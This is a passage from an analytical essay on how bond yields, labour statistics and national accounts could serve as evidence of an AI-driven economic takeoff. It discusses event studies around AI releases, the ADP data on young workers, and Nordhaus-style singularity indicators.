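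Over 30 releases, these effects add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in annual growth, or 2.93 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. The second figure is hard to believe. The annual chance must have been at least 2.93% to fall that far, so before ChatGPT investors would have had to see at least a 26% chance of extinction or limitless abundance within a decade. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and consider other explanations.

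### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The simple model treats the whole economy as one person, but the people who gain from AI may not be the people whose saving sets the interest rate. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that most of the gains go to owners of shares and other risky assets. People who own few of these may expect their wages to lose value, so they put more money into safe bonds, and yields fall even as the economy booms.

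A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had found the opposite in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. Even the direction of the effect therefore depends on who is expected to get the gains, and we can't infer that from bond yields.

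Ricardo Caballero has proposed another explanation for falling rates, in which the gains from AI go to wealthy households, who save a larger share of what they have. Their extra savings push rates down, even if nobody expects to become poorer. Investors may also buy safe government bonds as a *hedge*, an asset that keeps its value if AI causes an economic disaster. The bonds are useful only if the government still pays its debts afterwards, so they can't hedge against extinction.

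Treasury bonds might also have become safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax and make the American government less likely to have trouble paying its debts. In simulations by the German development bank KfW (2026), tax revenue grows faster than the economy while spending does not, though tax cuts or wasted investment could undo the benefit. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American government default. Yields on highly rated company bonds also fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, so safer government debt is probably not the main explanation.

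None of these theories explains why yields fell on good news about AI but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. Around the 13 releases that pushed the Metaculus date later, the forecast probability of human-level AI by 2040 still rose by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 points around the others. Their explanation is plausible, but nearly all of those changes come from 2022 and 2023. After that, the forecast was almost always above 95% and had little room to rise.

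### Open models and the natural rate

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the exercise on 47 models, 23 of them open-weight (anyone can download and modify them). Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the releases of closed models but rose by roughly 10 around those of open ones. The effect across all releases was close to zero.

Open and closed models use similar technology, so it would be odd if one kind lowered growth expectations and the other raised them. Björkegren suggests that investors may care who gets the gains. A closed model mostly enriches its owner, while an open one might lead many firms to borrow and invest. This explanation fits Maresca's and Caballero's theories better than it fits the simple model. But the sample is small, and in some of his tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general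 trend. He also found that the direction in which the Metaculus forecast had moved made no meaningful difference, which casts some doubt on Andrews and Farboodi's main result.

These studies all test for the effect of particular news. Real rates have also risen overall, and some economists have attributed part of the increase to AI. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested this idea. They used four models and daily bond prices to estimate the *natural rate*, or r∗, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. By September 2025 it had risen by 116 basis points on average from its low points in 2020 and 2021.

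They then added up how much estimates of the natural rate changed in three-day windows around different kinds of news. The estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around 26 AI release dates. They also fell around US Federal Reserve meetings, and news about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, so the rise remains largely unexplained.

Three-day windows leave less time for unrelated events to interfere than the six-week or twelve-week windows that Andrews and Farboodi used. Yields fell in both studies, which makes the result more believable, though the studies share most of their dates. However, the short windows miss anything investors learn gradually, from company earnings or from using AI at work. AI could still have raised the natural rate through this gradual learning, and a study of release dates would not detect it.

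### Would bond investors know?

Bond investors can react only to what they know, and AI companies keep the best evidence about research speed private. A Treasury bond trader in 2027 may know little more than any other reader of the news about whether a takeoff has begun.

The usual reply is that a few well-informed traders are enough, because they can profit from everyone else's mistake. Such a trader can *sell short*, which means borrowing a bond, selling it and buying it back later. Suppose the bond is inflation-protected and makes a single payment after 30 years. If its yield rises from 2% to 4% within a year, its price falls by about 43%, and the trader keeps most of the difference.

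But the trade pays off only if other investors change their minds in time. If yields stay low until the takeoff is under way, the profit may arrive when everyone is rich and extra money matters little, and if humanity goes extinct it never arrives. The trader also has to withstand any losses before then. On Andrews and Farboodi's figures, someone who had bet on rising yields because of AI would have lost money around the releases that seemed to prove them right. I therefore expect informed traders to correct a small mistake about next year's inflation much more reliably than a large mistake about a takeoff in 2032.

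A prediction about interest rates also depends on an estimate of what rates would be without AI. If other forces, such as an ageing population saving for retirement, would have held the real rate at zero, a yield of 2% would be compatible with an 18% chance of extinction within ten years. If the rate would have been 2% anyway, the same yield implies no risk. Nobody knows the baseline to within a couple of percentage points, so the level of yields can't rule out a modest chance of takeoff.

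A gradual rise wouldn't point clearly to AI either, because governments are borrowing more and investors may demand a higher return to hold the extra debt. Ordinary Treasury yields also include expected inflation, so TIPS yields are a better measure for this test, although they still vary with how easily investors can sell the bonds. According to Haver Analytics, estimated neutral (or natural) rates are above their 2019 levels in all eleven advanced economies it covers. This makes a purely American cause unlikely, but expectations about AI could have risen everywhere too.

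Central bankers' beliefs about AI also make long-term rates harder to interpret. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to hold down inflation and so allow lower rates. If he acts on that view, real yields could fall early in an actual takeoff.

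### What would count as evidence

Ten-year TIPS yielded roughly 2% in late 2025. A half-point rise would be almost no evidence about takeoff, and even a full-point rise could come from deficits or a change in Federal Reserve policy. The ten-year yield rose by more than two points in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

An ordinary technology boom can also raise rates. Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) notes that real rates were quite high during the internet boom of the mid-to-late 1990s, and ten-year TIPS yielded a little over 4% when the boom peaked in early 2000. The economics writer Matthew Klein adds that real rates were already well above today's level when that boom began. A return to 4% would therefore be about as consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view as with a takeoff.

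The timing of a rise would be more informative than its size. If investors expected a takeoff in about five years, the rate for the next five years would hardly change, while the rate for the five years after that, called the five-year, five-year-forward rate, would jump. In the example with a 10% chance of 30% growth, the forward rate would rise from 2% to 3.6%, while the ten-year yield would rise only to 2.8%. A tester can calculate the forward rate from published five- and ten-year yields, then check whether it has also risen in other countries and whether it rises on days with major AI news. A change in Federal Reserve policy would mostly affect rates for the nearer years, but worries about government debt could also affect rates for the later ones.

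A reasonable threshold would be a forward rate above 5%, with similar rises abroad and no sudden worsening of government finances. If this had a 20% chance of happening in the year before a takeoff and a 2% chance in a year without one, seeing it would have a likelihood ratio of 10. Not seeing it would have a ratio of 80/98, or about 0.82, and would lower a 20% probability of takeoff only to about 17%.

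These numbers depend on how likely bond investors are to notice a coming takeoff. Someone as confident in markets as Chow and colleagues might raise that chance from 20% to 80%, in which case calm yields would cut the probability of takeoff from 20% to about 5%. Someone who accepts Maresca's 2026 model would expect yields to stay flat or fall before a takeoff, and so would learn almost nothing from calm yields. The event studies so far favour the second view, since yields fell when AI news was good. For 2027, I would give low yields a likelihood ratio of at least 0.8.

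## Reading employment and wage data

Employment statistics record what employers have already done, unlike long-term interest rates, which depend on what investors expect AI to do. Overall US employment data show nothing unusual so far, and unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. The clearest sign of a possible AI effect is among people in their early twenties, but economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

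### What should change first

An employer who needs fewer people usually starts by hiring fewer. Suppose AI lets a company do the same work with 10% fewer staff, and 20% of its staff leave every year anyway. The company can reach its new size in six months without dismissing anyone, just by not replacing the people who leave. Rapid automation should therefore show up in roughly this order:

1. Employers advertise fewer jobs and hire fewer people in *exposed* occupations, meaning those whose tasks AI can do, such as programming and customer service.
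2. Employment of young people in those occupations falls, because they depend most on new hiring.
3. Pay in those occupations grows more slowly, as more people compete for each job.
4. Employers dismiss experienced staff, and total employment in exposed occupations falls.
5. Total employment falls across the economy, and so does participation, as some people who lose their jobs stop looking for work.

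Job advertisements should respond early, but they are noisy. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reported that the gap in job postings between the most and least exposed occupations was 29% in September, down from 40% in July. AI didn't become that much less useful in two months, so most of the change must have another cause. Employers can also advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

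A takeoff inside AI companies could come before any of these changes. If the leading companies replaced 10,000 researchers and engineers with AI in a single month, the loss would be less than a tenth of the margin of error in the national payroll figures. Labour data can be used to test whether AI is automating ordinary work, but not to rule out a research takeoff that has only just begun.

### Why employment need not fall

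Automation can increase employment in an occupation if customers respond to lower prices by buying much more. Suppose AI makes each worker a times as productive and firms cut their prices in proportion. Customers then buy a^ε times as much, where ε is the *price elasticity of demand*, a measure of how strongly purchases respond to price. Employment changes by a factor of

a^ε / a = a^(ε − 1)

If productivity doubles and ε is 0.5, employment falls by 29%. If ε is 1.5, employment rises by 41%.

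According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

The formula assumes that people still do part of the work. If AI does the whole job, extra demand creates no work for people. Employment of programmers can therefore rise if AI makes them much more productive, but not if AI has replaced them.

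New companies can also create jobs that nobody had before. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) found that new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, while existing firms lost a net average of almost a million a year. In the paper's model of AI, existing firms cut hours first, and new products create work later.

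In this model, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25% and then recover. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly firms can expand, but they suggest that labour data might distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one even if AI ends up with the same abilities in both.

Esposito and Zhang also looked at actual job gains and losses up to the first quarter of 2026 and found that the industries most exposed to language models had done no worse than others. They point out that their model predicts this result if adoption is gradual, but that the result would be the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

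### The gap for young workers

The most influential evidence that AI has already reduced employment comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any given month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do, then compared employment in these groups by workers' age.

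Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

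The gap came from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed occupations did not become more likely to lose or leave their jobs, and base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and other occupations. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the highly exposed occupations. The first two changes in the sequence above have appeared in these data, but the later ones have not.

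Two findings suggest that AI is a cause. Using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of young people fell in the first group but showed no consistent decline in the second. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, although those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

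The main reason for doubt is that the gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, young people's employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the ADP sample, the gap was 13.2 points. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the most exposed jobs grew much faster than the least exposed in the Census Bureau's data but slightly more slowly in ADP's.

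A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains some of this. Counting respondents without weights raises the national difference to 4.7 points, which is still only about a third of ADP's. ADP's sample also includes few very small firms, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at companies it doesn't cover. The 19% figure is a good measure of what happened at these firms, but not across the whole country.

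### Other explanations

Employers faced other changes besides AI in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, and a new tax rule stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development immediately. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting that.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could test each of these explanations:

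- **Interest rates.** The most exposed occupations fell behind the least exposed by 17.9 points among young workers, and by 17.8 points after an adjustment for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.
- **Tax rules.** The result hardly changed when they left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly without technology firms.
- **Earlier over-hiring.** Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. A correction can explain the first 13 points of that fall but not the other 17.

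Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the difference, from 18 points to 9. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the difference falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

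*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) traces the slower growth of AI-exposed occupations back to 2012, long before ChatGPT. The pattern became stronger in 2022–2025, but the paper's method can only show when the change happened, not whether AI caused it.

The most serious rival explanation is remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately, the two seemed to have similar effects. An occupation two standard deviations more exposed to either one had a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated the effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from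 zero.

Remote work could plausibly have this effect, because new employees are harder to train and supervise from a distance. The timing also fits, since the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out (Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*). A study of new workers' pay, described by Temple University (2026), found lower earnings in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent effect of exposure to AI.

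However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work and still found a 15-point difference in the ADP data. They suspect the two studies disagree because Lambert and Schindler used different data, drawn from online professional profiles and job advertisements. The studies also defined "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age, which may contribute to the disagreement.

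Remote work and exposure to AI usually occur together, and in such cases a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to whichever cause researchers measured more accurately. Companies state in their advertisements whether a job is remote, whereas exposure to AI is an estimate of what AI could do in that job. The regression could therefore attribute part of AI's effect to remote work. The two causes may also reinforce each other, if remote work split junior jobs into separate digital tasks that AI could later take over.

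The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, even though those without degrees are less exposed to AI. This suggests that something other than AI weakened the job market for all young people, but AI could still have made it worse for some of them.

AI probably explains part of the 19% gap, but probably not all of it. Even if it did, the gap would be weak evidence about takeoff, because employers could also hire fewer junior programmers and customer-service staff if change were slow. If a gap of this size had a 60% chance under the fast scenario and a 40% chance under the slow one, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.5.

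### Changes in the mix of occupations

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks for AI's effects in the whole labour market instead of one age group. Its researchers measure how much the *occupational mix*, the share of workers in each type of job, has changed since ChatGPT came out. A common way to express such a change is

D = ½ × Σ |share now − share then|

with the sum taken over all occupations. If 2% of all workers moved from office jobs to care work and nothing else changed, D would be 2%.

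Writing for Brookings about their first results, the researchers described the labour market as broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They reached the same conclusion in an update that Fortune (2026) reported in February. They also tracked how long people in exposed occupations stay unemployed, a duration that would probably rise if AI were eliminating those jobs.

These findings are compatible with the ADP study because the young workers it describes are a small group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If employment among these exposed young workers would otherwise have grown by 10% but instead fell by 11%, the missing jobs equal at most about 1.2% of total employment in 2022 (10% × 57% × 21%). Even if all those young people took jobs in other occupations, D would rise by only about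 one percentage point. The occupational mix is better suited to detecting rapid automation across many age groups.

### Reading a monthly jobs report

The US jobs report for November 2026 shows why it is hard to draw conclusions from a single month. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, and average hourly pay was 3.0% higher than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*.

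The jobs figure comes from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives the monthly change a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 122,000. The true change in November could easily have been anything from a loss of 128,000 jobs to a gain of 116,000. The shortfall of 96,000 from economists' forecasts is within the 122,000 margin.

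The bureau also revises its estimates as more employers reply. It first reported a gain of 29,000 jobs for September, then raised the estimate to 60,000, and cut it to 3,000 in the November report. A test of takeoff predictions is therefore more reliable if it uses revised figures and looks at changes over a year. Over the 12 months before November, employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month.

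Slow job growth could have a cause other than AI, since there are fewer people to hire. The labour force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier, and economists cite retirements and tighter immigration as possible reasons. If AI had pushed large numbers of people out of work, we would expect either higher unemployment or more people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, although that figure is also noisy.

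Labour force participation was 61.8%, already close to the 61.5% that economists expected for 2030 if AI progress was slow. Ageing lowers participation even without AI, so the rate for people aged 25 to 54 is a better test of AI's effect.

The industry figures don't show a consistent AI effect either. Finance had lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. But the bureau estimated at the time that professional and business services, which also include many jobs exposed to AI, had added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026.

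### How small an effect can the household survey detect?

Unemployment and participation come from a separate survey of about 60,000 households. The monthly change in the national unemployment rate has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, but changes in small groups are much harder to measure. For example, the unemployment rate for teenagers fell from 14.6% in June 2026 to 12.1% in July, then rose to 14.1% in August. Their job prospects probably didn't change that much.

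We can estimate how large a gap between exposed and other young workers this survey could find. Suppose it reaches 50,000 people with jobs, of whom 8% are aged 22 to 25. If 57% of those work in exposed occupations, as in the ADP sample, the survey includes about 2,300 young workers in exposed occupations and 1,700 in others. When we compare the growth of the two groups between two dates, the standard error of the difference is roughly

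√(2/2,300 + 2/1,700) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. The 2 appears because chance affects the size of each group at both dates. A 90% confidence interval extends about 1.6 standard errors each way, which gives a margin of about 7 points. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap, the true gap would have to be about 2.5 standard errors, or 11 points.

The survey would therefore probably detect a national gap of 19%. It probably couldn't detect the widening from 15% to 19%, or a national gap of 2 to 5 points like the one in the American Community Survey. Changes within a single occupation are even harder to detect. If the sample included 100 young programmers, the margin of error for the change in their number would be about 23%, so an apparently stable figure would be almost no evidence that AI had not affected them.

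The real margins are somewhat wider because the survey selects households in clusters. Averaging over 12 months narrows them, but by less than 12 separate samples would, because the survey interviews the same households several times. The main advantage of the ADP study is that payroll records cover far more people, but a larger sample can't remove the bias from studying an unusual set of firms.

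### From adoption to output

AI can affect jobs only where firms use it. According to Employ America, 3.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey reported using AI in September 2023. By the summer of 2026, 22% did. Much of that growth comes from a change in the survey question, which originally covered AI used in producing goods or services and now covers its use in any business function. On the newer question, adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

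If adoption follows an S-curve, its *odds* (the share of firms that use AI divided by the share that don't) grow by a constant factor in each equal period. The odds rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, a factor of about 1.28. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI around the end of 2029. That is faster than electricity spread, but too gradual for rapid automation of the whole economy. The survey also counts a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot the same as one that has automated half its work, so a high adoption rate would be weak evidence of widespread automation.

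When AI increases programmers' output, customers can see much less of the benefit. A study by He and colleagues found about twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, at one firm that had adopted AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

If releases are proportional to coding activity raised to some power θ, a 180% increase in activity and a 30% increase in releases give 2.8^θ = 1.3, so θ is about 0.25. Doubling releases would require about 15 times as much coding activity. This calculation is pessimistic because 180% is the top of the range. If coding activity had only doubled, θ would be about 0.38, and doubling releases would require about six times as much activity.

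Some of the bottlenecks in AI research probably apply here too, since people still have to decide what to build and to review the code. The missing downloads suggest that users' limited time and attention for new software is another bottleneck.

These bottlenecks affect employment in two opposite ways. People who do the work that AI can't speed up keep their jobs. But if customers don't want much more software, a company whose programmers become twice as productive has less reason to keep all of them. The net effect on jobs depends on which effect is stronger.

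Weak demand for new software would not stop a research takeoff, because AI companies can use better models in their own research even if nobody else wants them.

### Thresholds for rapid automation

A useful threshold should be well beyond what current trends would produce. The gap for young workers in the ADP data widened by 4 points in 11 months, so at that pace it would reach about 28% by mid-2028. The table's thresholds for that date are judgments, and a tester could reasonably choose somewhat different numbers.

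| Indicator | Latest figure | Slow automation by mid-2028 | Rapid automation by mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap, ages 22–25 (ADP) | 19% | About 28% | Above 40% |
| Employment gap, ages 35–49 (ADP) | No comparable gap | Below 5% | Above 10% |
| Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations (ADP) | Up about 4% since November 2022 | Little change | Down 10% in two years |
| Unemployment at age 25 and over, graduates and people with only a high-school diploma | 2.6% and 3.8% | Lower for graduates | Higher for graduates for six months |

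The figures for older workers matter most, because remote work or disrupted schooling could widen the gap for people in their early twenties but would not readily explain job losses among experienced accountants and programmers. Higher unemployment among graduates than among people who finished only high school would also suggest an effect from AI, because it would be a striking reversal of the usual pattern and graduates are more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

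A recession could push some of these indicators past their thresholds, so a tester should check whether employment is also falling in construction, restaurants and other work that AI can't yet do. At least one of the changes should also appear in national data, since the ADP sample may not represent the country. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the ADP figures, so anyone can follow the first three indicators between papers.

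Suppose that passing at least three of the four thresholds, without a recession, had a 40% chance if AI was rapidly automating ordinary work and a 2% chance if it was not. Passing would then have a likelihood ratio of 20, and failing would have a ratio of 60/98, or about 0.61. Failing would lower a 20% probability of rapid automation to about 13%. If a takeoff was still confined to AI companies in mid-2028, the chance of passing might be only 10%. Failing would then have a ratio of about 0.92 and would lower a 20% probability of that kind of takeoff only to about 19%.

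## Reading growth, productivity and capital's share of income

If AI replaced workers across the economy, the effect would eventually show up in the *national accounts*, the official statistics on what a country produces and who receives the income. These statistics are the most direct test of explosive growth, and so far they look ordinary. But they lag, so anyone using them to test a takeoff prediction also needs to know how long a takeoff could be under way before they changed.

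### Nordhaus's six signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) worked out how a coming takeoff should show up in growth, productivity and capital's share of income. He defined an economic singularity as a point after which AI makes growth keep accelerating, and dated it to the year when growth passes 20%.

In his model, firms produce output with capital and labour. Capital, mainly computers and software, improves quickly, and labour does not. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If σ is 1.25, a 1% fall in the cost of machines relative to wages leads firms to use 1.25% more machines per worker, so machines take a larger share of their spending. If σ is below 1, machines take a smaller share as they get cheaper, and the supply of labour limits growth. In the simplest version of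 the model,

α / (1 − α) = c × (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where α is capital's share of income, K is the amount of capital, A is how productive each unit of it is, L is labour and c is a constant.

A singularity of this kind should come with six signs:

1. Capital and labour are *gross substitutes*, meaning that σ is above 1. Otherwise scarce labour would hold back output however many machines firms bought.
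2. Productivity growth rises, because the input that improves fastest accounts for more and more of production.
3. Capital's share of income rises towards 100% as firms spend more on machines and less on wages.
4. The ratio of capital to output rises at an accelerating rate. Nordhaus counts capital by what it can do, so a computer that is twice as powerful is twice as much capital.
5. Computers and software make up a growing share of all capital, because they improve faster than buildings and trucks.
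6. A growing amount of productivity growth is missing from the official statistics. This checks whether the accounts are hiding an acceleration, since statisticians find it hard to value free or rapidly improving products.

In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth explodes only after about 70 years. Growth passes 20% around when capital's share passes 80%. It takes this long because raising capital's share from 40% to 80% makes α/(1 − α) six times as large. With σ at 1.25, the formula's exponent is only 0.2, so AK/L has to grow by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776. If σ were 2, the factor would be only 36.

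The date of a singularity therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can't measure precisely. Nordhaus found that it was close to 1 but couldn't tell whether it was above or below 1. Only two of his other signs were present. Information capital was a growing part of total capital, and capital's share of American income was rising by a little under half a percentage point a year. At that rate, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His conclusion was reasonable given his data, but it assumes that machines will keep replacing people about as easily as they did in the past, which better AI could change within a few years.

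### The Takeoff Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this exercise every month. The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's signs: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It leaves out σ, because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and unmeasured productivity, because nobody regularly publishes figures on it.

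The lab also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because it isn't sure which way the ratio would move. Companies may build a lot of equipment before output rises much, which would raise the ratio, but later each machine would produce more and more, which would lower it. Part of this disagreement with Nordhaus is about units, because capital measured by what it can do may rise relative to output while the number of machines per dollar of output falls.

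The lab then added other series, including output growth, energy use and real interest rates. These were the readings in June 2026:

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild evidence | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
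| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy consumption; ten-year real interest rate; two network-adjusted capital shares |
| Contradictory evidence | None |

The lab's own verdict was that there was "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". It assigns each reading by a fixed statistical rule:

1. Convert each indicator so that a rise points towards takeoff. Shares can't go above 100%, so the lab uses the logarithm of α/(1 − α) in place of α.
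2. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimate how long the indicator tends to stay above or below that trend.
3. Simulate many artificial histories from this fit and refit the model to each one, which allows for errors in the original estimate.
4. Simulate the years after 2019 from each refitted model, but hold the trend flat at its 2010 level.
5. Compare the average of the latest year's real data with the simulated averages. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild. A value at or below the 20th is contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

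The rule produces some false alarms by design. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the twelve indicators moved independently, at least five would still give a mild or strong reading about 7% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because several indicators measure related things.

Holding the trend flat from 2010 causes a bigger problem. Suppose a share had been rising by 0.3 points a year since the 1990s, and the 95th percentile was 2 points above the share's 2010 level. By 2020 the share would be 3 points above its 2010 level, so the tracker would show strong evidence of takeoff more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The lab knows this and counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. This is partly reasonable, because a capital share on its way to 100% has to keep rising.

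But both strong readings continue trends that, according to the lab's own notes, are older than current AI. Someone who expects no takeoff would also expect those trends to continue. If continuation had a 95% chance under the fast scenario and 85% under the slow one, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.1. A more useful test would be whether the indicator has risen above the old trend extended to the present. The tracker could easily publish both versions of the test.

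Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as higher profit margins or rising housing costs. The AI boom can raise it through depreciation, because many measures count the income that pays for replacing worn-out equipment as capital income. If companies own $1 trillion of AI equipment and a quarter of it wears out each year, replacing it costs $250 billion a year, or about 0.8% of American output. Capital's share could rise by nearly that much even if AI replaced no workers.

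The three mild readings mostly reflect the construction of AI, since data centres need computers, software and electricity whether or not anyone uses them productively. Information equipment has only regained the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s, after an internet boom that did not lead to a takeoff. Higher prices may explain part of the recovery, because the tracker values equipment at current cost. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. A tester who has already counted data-centre spending should not count these three readings again.

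### The network-adjusted capital share

The tracker's most interesting series measures how much of a dollar spent on a product goes to capital, including at every supplier along the way. An ordinary capital share covers one industry or the whole economy. A chip factory might have almost no staff but buy its materials from mines and chemical plants that employ many people, so its own accounts would make production look more automated than it is.

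For a product i, the network-adjusted share is

nᵢ = kᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ nⱼ

where kᵢ is the part of each dollar that pays for the producer's own capital, aᵢⱼ is the part that goes to supplier j, and nⱼ is that supplier's network-adjusted share. Suppose the factory pays 10 cents of each dollar in wages, 50 cents for its own capital and 40 cents to suppliers. Ignoring the suppliers, capital gets 50/60, or 83%, of the income the factory generates. If the suppliers' own network-adjusted share is 40%, the factory's is 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 66%.

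A capital share of 100% would mean that machines make the machines, with no paid human work anywhere in the chain. Explosive growth depends on this kind of loop. In a standard model with labour held fixed, doubling all the capital in the chain multiplies output by 2ⁿ, where n is capital's share. Output rises to 1.6 times its original level when n is 66% and doubles when n is 100%. The machines can keep doubling their own output without more people only when n is 100%.

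A sustained rise in capital's share in electronics would therefore be more informative than another record for the overall share, because electronics includes the chips that AI runs on. In June, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century.

Capital's share of income can mislead too. When chips are scarce, their makers earn very large profits, which count as capital income even if their factories employ as many people as before. Many of these factories are also outside the United States, so a calculation based only on American wages and profits could miss the most automated ones. A tester should look for a rise that lasts after chip prices fall.

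### The newest growth and productivity figures

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The rate was 2.2% in the second quarter and about 2.1% in the first. In the last quarter of 2025 it was only 0.2%, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Growth over the four quarters was about 2.2%, close to the recent average.

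First estimates of quarterly growth are also unreliable. The BEA's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. IBTimes UK's *Trump Claims GDP Revision Was 'Three Weeks Late' Despite BEA's Published Schedule* (2026) attributes much of the later increase to new data on software prices and retail sales, and puts the usual difference between the first two estimates at 0.5 points. President Trump called the first figure a deliberate error, but Wolfers (2026), in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, points out that the original report was labelled an advance estimate. The second-quarter rate changed almost as much, from 1.5% in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) to 2.2% in a later revision.

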